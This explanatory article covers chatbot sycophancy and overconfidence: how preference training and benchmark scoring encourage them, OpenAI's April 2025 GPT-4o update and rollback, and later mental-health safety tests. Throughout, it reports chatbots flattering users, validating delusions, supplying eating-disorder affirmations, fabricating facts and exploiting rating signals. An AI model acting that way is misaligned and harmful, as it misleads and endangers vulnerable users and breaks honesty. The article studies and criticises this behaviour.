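# When flattery and overconfidence in chatbots stop being harmless

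## How chatbots learn to flatter and overstate

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which developers first train to predict text and then adjust so that the answers suit users. These chatbots often have two faults. Sycophancy, or flattery, is the tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts warrant. Overconfidence is the tendency to state an answer with more certainty than its accuracy justifies.

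The same chatbot may recommend a film to one person and explain a drug dose to the next. Many people regard flattery and overconfidence in chatbots as low-stakes problems, irritating and occasionally embarrassing. Critics answer that this is true only in the settings where people have mostly used chatbots so far, and that the same faults do serious damage elsewhere. Training produces both faults before anyone decides what a particular chatbot is for.

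### Forms of sycophancy

The plainest form of flattery is agreeing with a user's false claim. Sometimes a chatbot gives the right answer, then abandons it when the user asks whether it is sure. Chatbots also praise weak work, such as a muddled essay or an unworkable business plan. And they validate users' conduct, for instance by assuring someone who has let a friend down that anyone would have done the same.

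Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants on four kinds of free-form writing task and found sycophancy in all five, by which they meant answers that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Later researchers used the term more broadly. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the chatbot responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Most of the papers, 44, covered open contradiction of a correct answer in favour of the user's error, while 12 covered open praise and only one covered quiet deference to the user's abilities.

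Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less on what it is. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184; only the average over the whole group was stable, at 0.960. The researchers gave their highest rating to switching from a correct to an incorrect answer after the user objects. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, but deferential language scored 0.21, close to neutral.

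SycEval, a benchmark that counts how often a model yields to factual objections, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice, ranks it as the least. Both rankings may be right, since the benchmarks measure different behaviours. A developer's claim to have reduced sycophancy therefore means little unless the developer says which behaviour was reduced.

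Some critics doubt that the measurements capture flattery at all. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found five common methods: giving the model a description of the user, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading keywords, pairing an image with misleading text, and having a second language model act as judge. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the answers, although flattery is by definition aimed at a person. They would call the behaviour "agreeableness bias" when no humans judge it. The objection is strongest for praise and validation, which have no answer key, and matters less when a chatbot replaces a right answer with a wrong one, which is a fault whatever it is called. Two papers from 2026 have begun to address this. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* is a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic an answer seems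 to people, and *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* grades answers by how far they validate the user's side of a conflict.

### Overconfidence and fabrication

*Pander Score* (2026) offers a narrow definition that helps separate flattery from overconfidence. It defines pandering as a model's support for a factual claim following the user's apparent stance, beyond any new evidence the user has supplied. A chatbot that revises its answer because the user sounds annoyed is pandering, but the same revision is appropriate if the user has pasted in a laboratory result that supports it. Researchers can test for pandering by asking the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a user's opinion attached, and comparing the replies.

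Chatbots can be overconfident even when the user has expressed no view for them to agree with. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. These dates are also fabrications, meaning invented content presented as real, which most writers call hallucination. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a plausible but wrong one.

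Researchers judge confidence by calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. A chatbot that is right six times in ten but states every answer as settled fact is badly calibrated, whatever its tone. A chatbot can also flatter and overstate at the same time. One item in the survey by Ye and colleagues described a model that expresses as much confidence as the user does, regardless of the evidence, and the annotators could not place it cleanly in their grid.

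### Why rated answers drift towards agreement

Most researchers trace sycophancy to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate highly. In the same survey, 88.7% of the experts named this kind of training as the primary cause.

1. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and fine-tune it on sample conversations so that it answers questions.
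2. The model generates two or more answers to each of many prompts, and human raters mark which answer they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons. It learns to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
4. Developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from the starting model.

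Raters want good answers, but training rewards the chatbot only for high ratings. Any behaviour that earns high ratings without being what the raters wanted is an exploit, and agreeing with the user can be one.

The calculation starts in step 3 with the usual preference model, Bradley-Terry, which assumes that raters choose answer A over answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. If p is the share of raters who choose A, then d = ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a user states a false belief and raters compare an agreeable wrong answer with a correct one. A 50–50 split would give the two answers equal scores, but if 55% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, its score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

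Step 4 enlarges the lead. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of this step, in which training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to sum to one. β represents how hard the developers optimise. Suppose a model starts out giving the agreeable wrong answer and the correct answer equally often, and raters favour the agreeable one 55 to 45. At β = 1 the agreeable answer appears 55% of the time, matching the raters. With the raters' preference unchanged, it appears 73% of the time at β = 5 and 88% at β = 10.

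The size of the shift also depends on the base model. A model that gives the agreeable wrong answer 1% of the time at the outset does so about 2.7% of the time at β = 5. Shapira and colleagues prove that the shift shrinks towards zero when the base model already answers a question one way almost every time. On this account, the risk is greatest where the model is unsure, which is also where a user is likely to need correcting by someone who knows.

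Optimisation can reduce agreement even when most raters prefer the agreeable answer in most cases, because its effect depends on the average log-odds of that preference over all pairs of agreeing and correcting answers. Suppose raters favour the agreeable answer 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% choose it in the tenth, where the flattery is crude. The first nine pairs contribute 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 to the average, and the tenth contributes 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.95), about −0.29. The total is negative, so optimisation reduces agreement because the raters' strong dislike of blatant flattery outweighs their mild preference for agreeable answers.

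Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake. They added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions, then had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each prompt. Publicly available reward models scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. To imitate optimisation, the researchers then drew several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest. Preference training therefore increases sycophancy on some questions and reduces it on others. Their mathematical analysis assumes unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation, which no company has, so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

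It is less clear why raters favour agreement. Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may find the agreeable answer kinder, or may simply share the user's misconception. They conjecture, but did not test, that if the second explanation is common, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o as overly flattering, which fits the general account.

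Newer measurements complicate the standard explanation. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models from five families, from base model to release. The base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version that had gone through later training did. This supports the standard explanation for one form of sycophancy. But they also found a second sycophantic behaviour with a different origin, and they note that earlier researchers had detected sycophancy in models with no preference training.

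In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer another possible explanation. They planted a wrong answer in multiple-choice questions and varied who endorsed it. Four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, followed an apparently credible outside source far more often than they followed the user, though an unsupported claim swayed them more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference. The researchers conclude that models defer to users partly because they weigh evidence poorly, giving too much credit to any claim in front of them. The audience test weakens the idea that chatbots flatter to please whoever is reading. Training on ratings could still be a cause, since a habit learned that way could appear regardless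 of who reads the answer.

Their results also matter for efforts to reduce flattery, because they show that a model can score well on a flattery test by resisting suggestions in general. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted a reliable source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, even though the suggestion was correct on half of the questions.

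### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Overconfidence has a simpler incentive. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. A model that guesses on a thousand questions, with a 10% chance of being right on each, earns about 100 points and makes about 900 false statements. A model that answers "I don't know" every time earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used evaluations and found that nine used all-or-nothing grading with no credit for admitting uncertainty.

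Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and the 10% guess now scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so the model does better by not answering. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and even an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses a point on average. They base their case on this reasoning and a review of benchmarks. They did not train a model under each scoring rule and compare the falsehoods, so it is unknown how much of the problem the remedy would remove.

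Some of the trouble starts before humans rate any answers. A base model learns to imitate patterns in its training text, but some facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday, for example, can't be predicted from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time, even if every date in the data is correct. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had derived a simpler form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Base models also make errors because their training text contains errors and because they handle some tasks badly, such as counting the letters in a word.

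None of this makes fabrication inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate, though few people would want it as a chatbot. Later training also removes some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but it can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, in which the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterward.

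### What sets the stakes

Kalai and colleagues remark that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect the harm it is likely to do, but set the idea aside as impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and its users. The stakes of an answer are how much people lose if it is wrong and someone acts on it, and whether they can undo the loss. Stakes vary with the setting, meaning where people use a chatbot, what they use it for, who they are, and what checks come before anyone acts.

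The stakes depend mostly on four factors. The first is the size of the loss from a single mistake. The second is whether anyone can reverse that loss, as a shopper can by returning a jacket but a patient cannot after taking a dose. The third is whether someone checks the answer before anyone acts on it, which lowers the stakes if the checker can spot the error and has time to look. The fourth is how many people receive the answers, since small losses add up. AI safety researchers also use "low-stakes" in a stricter, formal sense, meaning that no small number of answers matters much.

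The following figures are invented. They compare two uses of one chatbot that gives a faulty answer 5% of the time in both.

| | Film tips | Medication answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty answers (5%) | 50,000 | 500 |
| Faulty answers that someone acts on | 25,000 (half) | 100 (a fifth) |
| Cost of each mistake | $5 | $50,000 |
| Total cost | $125,000 | $5,000,000 |

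The medication answers cost 40 times as much in total, though there are only a hundredth as many of them. Each costs $500 on average, compared with 12.5 cents for an answer in the other column. The model is equally faulty in both columns, so the whole difference comes from the setting. A real chatbot may well err more often in one field than in another, but only measurement can show whether it does.

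If patients acted on every faulty medication answer, the cost would rise to $25 million. If pharmacists caught 99% of the faulty answers, it would fall to $250,000, still double the cost of the film tips. The film tips become expensive only in large numbers. At 40 million tips, their cost would equal that of the medication answers.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes classifying sycophantic answers partly by "impact severity", which combines the loss of accuracy with the possible real-world consequences. This rating is useful for deciding what to fix first, but less useful for explaining where a danger comes from, because it doesn't separate the answer's inaccuracy from the effects of the setting where someone reads it.

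The table also puts every loss in dollars, which hides whether the loss can be reversed. A viewer who sat through a bad film can pick a better one the next evening, but a patient whose kidneys fail after a wrong dose may not recover. Correcting the chatbot a week later protects only future patients.

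## The view that the faults are minor and get corrected

Those who call the two faults low-stakes think companies can find and fix them like other bugs. They argue that most use is casual, that users notice fawning and complain about it, and that companies can measure it and train chatbots to do it less. They also argue that most adults can tell a chatbot's encouragement from a fact.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, has argued along these lines while admitting some harm. In 2025, after reports that some users had lost touch with reality, he wrote on X that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states", as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a digest of a New York Times investigation. That October, he said in a livestreamed question session that "some users really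 love" GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model until August, and that it was harming others. He promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes the session.

OpenAI's own data supports the claim that the worst cases are rare. The company estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, as cited in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT has since reached 900 million weekly users, and 0.07% of that is 630,000 people. The chatbot didn't necessarily harm any of them, since some people hold delusional beliefs whether or not they use one. Nicholls and colleagues warn that researchers can't yet separate the cases that chatbots cause from those that only coincide with their use. The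 figure also doesn't cover everyone at risk. Clinicians told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the danger, because people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable to constant validation, and studies suggest they could make up 5% to 15% of the population.

Some users credit the agreeable model with benefits. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Others compared the alarm over the model to the panic about violent videogames. Neither these accounts nor the crisis reports can establish how often the model helped or harmed people, but the users' accounts explain why a company might hesitate to remove warmth along with flattery.

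OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, withdrew it and published a detailed explanation in little more than a week. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) presented the failure as a correctable bug, comparing the explanation to a good post-mortem of a service outage, except that the AI's personality had broken.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI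 wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a correct answer 0.3 points above an agreeable wrong one, while the thumbs data score the agreeable answer 0.2 points higher. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the correct answer leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.20. If OpenAI split the weight evenly, the lead would shrink to 0.05. With 70% of the weight on the thumbs data, the agreeable answer would lead by 0.05. Under the idealised training rule that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analysed, with β = 10 and a model that starts out giving both answers equally often, the agreeable answer would appear 12%, 38% and 62% of the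 time in the three cases.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. A few days earlier, it had given a shorter one in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The two explanations are consistent, because a thumbs-up records how an answer felt when the user read it.

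Before launch the update went through several kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, a small number of real users tried the new model while OpenAI tracked their thumbs ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they used it. They seemed to like it.
- Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, did not name sycophancy as a problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off.
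- Safety evaluations concentrated on malicious users, with some tests of high-stakes questions about suicide and health.

No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance. OpenAI therefore had only a few testers' unease to weigh against good metrics. It relied on the metrics, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

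The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted about five days.

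OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. It admitted it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It also said people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

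### Comic replies and dangerous ones

Once users on X and Reddit noticed the change, they began baiting the chatbot. One asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT cited his thoughtfulness and replied that he "might actually be closer to that than you realize". Exchanges like this made the update a popular joke, and Willison heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

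Around the same time, another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes an update that endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI itself said the model had gone beyond compliments to validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

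The same update produced both kinds of reply, because training had made the model more willing to go along with whatever users said. The man fishing for compliments was not harmed. But a real patient could have sent the same message as the person pretending to have an eating disorder, and the reply would have encouraged that patient to starve.

### Whether the fault revealed itself

The episode partly supports the claim that users catch flattery. Within days, members of the public found a fault that offline tests had missed, and OpenAI acted on their complaints. But the users in the A/B tests had approved of the model. Thumbs-up ratings are a poor way to detect flattery because flattery pleases the person giving the rating. The people who raised the alarm were mostly probing the model for absurd answers and showing them to strangers, whom the model had not flattered.

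Someone who comes to a chatbot for reassurance is badly placed to correct it. Nicholls and colleagues point out that a person in the early stages of psychosis may be distressed by uncertainty over whether strange experiences are real or a sign of illness. A chatbot that treats the experiences as real and fits them into a coherent explanation can wrongly end that uncertainty, and the person may feel relief.

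When OpenAI reversed the April update to GPT-4o, it went back to a March version that was still sycophantic, the Journal reported. The commentary *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* cites a Rolling Stone article on users whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and says this pattern existed before the April update made it much worse. Nicholls and colleagues, who tested the original GPT-4o of May 2024, conclude that the conditions for harm were already visible at its release. Yet the weakness drew little notice for about a year, and few people reported delusions linked to the model until successive updates had made it more flattering. The researchers can't say whether cases then increased or whether people began looking for them.

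Their scoring helps to explain why. They rated each reply from 0 to 3 on several behaviours, scoring praise of the user separately from acceptance of the user's delusion. GPT-4o averaged only 1.00 for praise and was the least warm of the five models they tested, but it averaged 2.13 for accepting the delusion. When the simulated user said that something outside him was putting thoughts into his head, a classic symptom of schizophrenia, the model called this a "fascinating development". When he proposed stopping his psychiatric medication, the model suggested consulting the prescriber, but it also accepted his claim that the drugs dulled his perception and proposed keeping a log of what came through without them. Neither reply reads like flattery, so a user who had learned to discount compliments might not have noticed a problem.

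A chatbot's replies can also each look benign while the conversation as a whole shows someone deteriorating. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions (2026)* started from that premise and followed 15 models through 30 simulated days of conversation with a user developing psychosis. It identified four distinct courses that the models took, each harmful in a different way.

By September 2026 Reddit users disagreed about whether ChatGPT still flattered them. Some said it had dialled the flattery back, some that it was as bad as ever, and others that it had only become harder to spot, according to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. The article's writer told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and asked whether it agreed. It replied that it agreed with part of that. In a fresh conversation she said that social media had made people lonelier, and it replied "Broadly,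 yes". She tried each version once, so the difference may be chance, or the second opinion may be better supported. A slight tendency to agree with the user would be hard to detect within one conversation, because users see only the reply to the opinion they expressed.

Overconfidence is even harder to notice than flattery. Some readers learn to distrust a flattering tone, but a fluent, specific wrong answer, such as a false birthday, looks just like a correct one. Only someone who already knows the answer or checks it will find the mistake.

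### Why GPT-4o stayed in service until February 2026

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers (Fortune, 2026). It remained available until 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it was withdrawn.

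People inside OpenAI credited the model with large jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to the Journal, and the company had trained updates to it on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers. It also had devoted users, whose questions swamped Altman's October session. By early 2026 only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, though that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. They had to pay at least $20 a month and select it from a menu.

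OpenAI said it retired the model because of declining traffic. But according to the Journal's sources, officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. By then 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing were before a California judge. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, said that most of the 300 delusion cases it had collected involved GPT-4o.

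These events weaken the case that complaints lead to correction. In April 2025 most of the pressure on OpenAI was to make the model less agreeable, and the company moved within days. In August the loudest users wanted the agreeable model back, and OpenAI restored it just as quickly. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against its final withdrawal, one of which demanded Altman's retirement instead. Users wanted opposite things, so OpenAI had to decide which of them to heed. A week before the withdrawal, Altman said on a podcast that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and something to worry about more.

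### The improvement since 2025

OpenAI says that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. It also says that its newer models followed safety policy in roughly 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Digital Trends reported both claims in October 2026, drawing on a Wall Street Journal article, and noted that the test results were the company's own. Outside researchers have also found large improvements, chiefly Nicholls and colleagues, a team from the City University of New York and King's College London, and Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave.

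| What the test measured | Earlier models | Later models | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that followed policy in long simulated self-harm conversations | 86% | about 99% | OpenAI |
| Compliance with desired behaviour in over 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations | 27% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 92% (GPT-5, October 2025) | OpenAI |
| Simulated conversations in which the model reinforced delusions or mania | 69–82% (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5) | about 2–36% (newest models) | Transluce |
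| Average risk in replies to a delusional user, from 0 to 3 | 1.51 (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 0.12 (GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025) | Nicholls and colleagues |

The second row, from *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, shows that a lower sycophancy score may indicate little about safety. OpenAI credited the GPT-5 generation of August 2025 with the two-thirds cut, but in the company's own later test, the August model behaved as intended in barely a quarter of the difficult conversations. A psychiatrist and a psychologist who posed as patients also reported that GPT-5 often encouraged delusional thinking, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*. When one of them claimed to be "the next Einstein", the chatbot accepted the claim and offered to model cryptocurrency investments related to a supposed discovery.

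OpenAI changed the model again that October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes training it with mental-health experts to recognise distress and calm a conversation down, rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and adding reminders to take breaks. The company reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards, and used language models to grade the accompanying safety evaluations, according to an addendum to GPT-5's safety documentation. Independent clinicians reviewed one set of challenging cases and found 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o gave, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*. In 2026 OpenAI reported a further 50% improvement in safe responses to long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 16% in cases of harm to others. A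 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, so the figure is hard to interpret without its starting point.

The 99% figure measures compliance per response, but a person in crisis may receive many responses in one conversation. If each response had a 1% chance of breaking policy and the failures were independent, a conversation with 50 responses would contain at least one failure about 39% of the time (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the share lower. At 86% compliance, the same calculation gives a failure in almost every conversation. The improvement is large by either measure, but 99% compliance per response can still leave failures in many long conversations. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards work less well in long conversations.

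In September 2025 Nicholls and colleagues held a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant on the ordinary ChatGPT website. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn user who came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. By the end the chatbot had taken a name and claimed an emerging consciousness, and it was helping Lee log evidence for his belief. The researcher had planned this escalation, so the conversation does not show how often GPT-5 would drift that way unprompted, but it shows that the model could be led there within weeks of its launch.

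The team then sent five models the same worrying messages, with none, some or all of this conversation attached as though it were the model's own history. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the history grew. They sometimes took responsibility for the earlier replies, having no way to know that another model had written them, and used the established relationship to steer Lee towards help. The team said GPT-5.2 had "effectively reversed" GPT-4o's safety profile, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*.

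The study was small. The researchers collected one reply for each combination of model, history and message, and one rater scored most of the replies, although agreement was good on those scored by more than one rater. They also used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the comparison does not measure progress since the more flattering version of April 2025.

Transluce ran a far larger test, with more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants. Automated judges scored the conversations on 14 behaviours that clinical experts helped define. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would still write fiction about suicide when the details suggested that the user was describing their own, and they sometimes helped with farewell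 notes. A model may now recommend professional help and supply the harmful text in the same reply, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

A separate test by the company Mpathic, which used role plays by 50 licensed clinicians, also found that models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases (Axios, *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026). Developers seem to have made the most progress on obvious signs.

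Both of the main outside tests used the API, which is the channel for software developers, while most people use an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion (2026)* compared the two channels for ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 over 56 conversations and found large differences in performance. Transluce, which had special access from three developers, found that the consumer apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. The API scores may therefore be wrong for the apps, but there is no good reason to assume they are too harsh.

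Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Axios that it had invested heavily in expert-informed training and in classifiers, programs that detect signs of crisis in conversations. Its models, like OpenAI's, have improved. Claude Opus 4 was among the older models that reinforced delusions or mania in at least 69% of Transluce's conversations, and Opus 4.5 was one of the two safe models in the New York and London study.

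Luke Nicholls, who led that study, concludes that the danger is "a result of specific engineering and alignment choices" rather than a flaw in the technology. This is good evidence that companies can correct the fault, but each one has to choose to do so. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, seven months after OpenAI's public rollback. They scored 1.91 and 1.60 for risk, no better than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

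## The dispute over whether the danger lies in the setting or the model

People who accept that flattery and overconfidence can do serious harm still disagree about where to prevent it. Some would add safeguards in particular settings, for instance by having a pharmacist check a chatbot's answers about doses or by keeping it out of therapy. Others would train the model to flatter and guess less wherever people use it. The choice affects who pays for the safeguards and who is responsible for the harm when they fail.

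### The case for acting in the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended the setting view in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that questions about safety can't be answered without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing, where a fraudster sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or file. The email may say only that a deadline is near and that an attachment needs attention. The malicious part is the web page or file, which the model has no access to. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails, which would also rule out ordinary marketing.

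They add that even a model that never stated a falsehood could serve a disinformation campaign, because the campaigner could ask it for accurate news summaries and supply the misleading context separately. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading stories on social media had 50 times the effect of false ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Email scanners and lists of blocked addresses stop phishing whether a person or a program wrote the message. A company that reviews an account's whole history, perhaps hundreds of queries, can judge the user's intentions better than a model that must decide on one request at a time.

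The same reasoning seems to apply to flattery and overconfidence. Excessive praise for a business plan does little harm if the plan is a daydream, but a great deal if the reader is about to remortgage a house to fund it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, likewise defines low stakes as a feature of the setting. On this view, a developer can't judge whether a 5% rate of faulty answers is acceptable without knowing who will act on them and who will check them first.

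But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they placed "overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice" outside the essay's scope. They said it makes sense to study models to understand those harms, and pointed to an investigation in which most models often answered questions about elections incorrectly.

The exception follows from their own reasoning. A model can't identify a phishing email because the malicious part lies outside the conversation. When a chatbot endorses a user's false claim about a drug, both the claim and the endorsement are in the conversation. The conversation usually doesn't show how much harm the mistake will do, since the user could be a curious student or a patient about to take the tablets. Missing context therefore explains why a model can't assess the stakes, but it doesn't excuse the error. Personal advice is a harder case, because a chatbot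 that assures someone they treated a friend fairly has only that person's account, and no training could supply the friend's.

Other writers extend the setting view from individual users to institutions. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University compares focusing on models to focusing on the levees that broke during Hurricane Katrina. After the storm, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay also discusses how long conversations with chatbots can weaken the effects of safety training. Developers may forbid such uses in their terms of service, but carmakers have to plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even when a contract prohibits it.

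Ludovic Terren, in *Beyond Safe Models* (2025), asks whether the organisation using a model has good incentives and the capacity to catch mistakes. He points out that European law puts a multinational with its own lawyers and auditors in the same risk class as a small recruitment company using an off-the-shelf tool. His leading example of a bad incentive is a social media platform that profits from attention. With chatbots, the setting and the model are harder to separate. OpenAI both runs and trains ChatGPT, and when it rewarded its model for users' thumbs-up ratings in April 2025, an incentive that Terren would place in the setting became part of the model.

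### What the law regulates

The EU's AI Act partly follows the setting view. It classifies many systems by their purpose, and its *Annex III* lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and the courts. Systems with these uses must meet requirements for accuracy, risk assessment and human oversight. A use that isn't listed is not high-risk under Annex III, however dangerous it may be.

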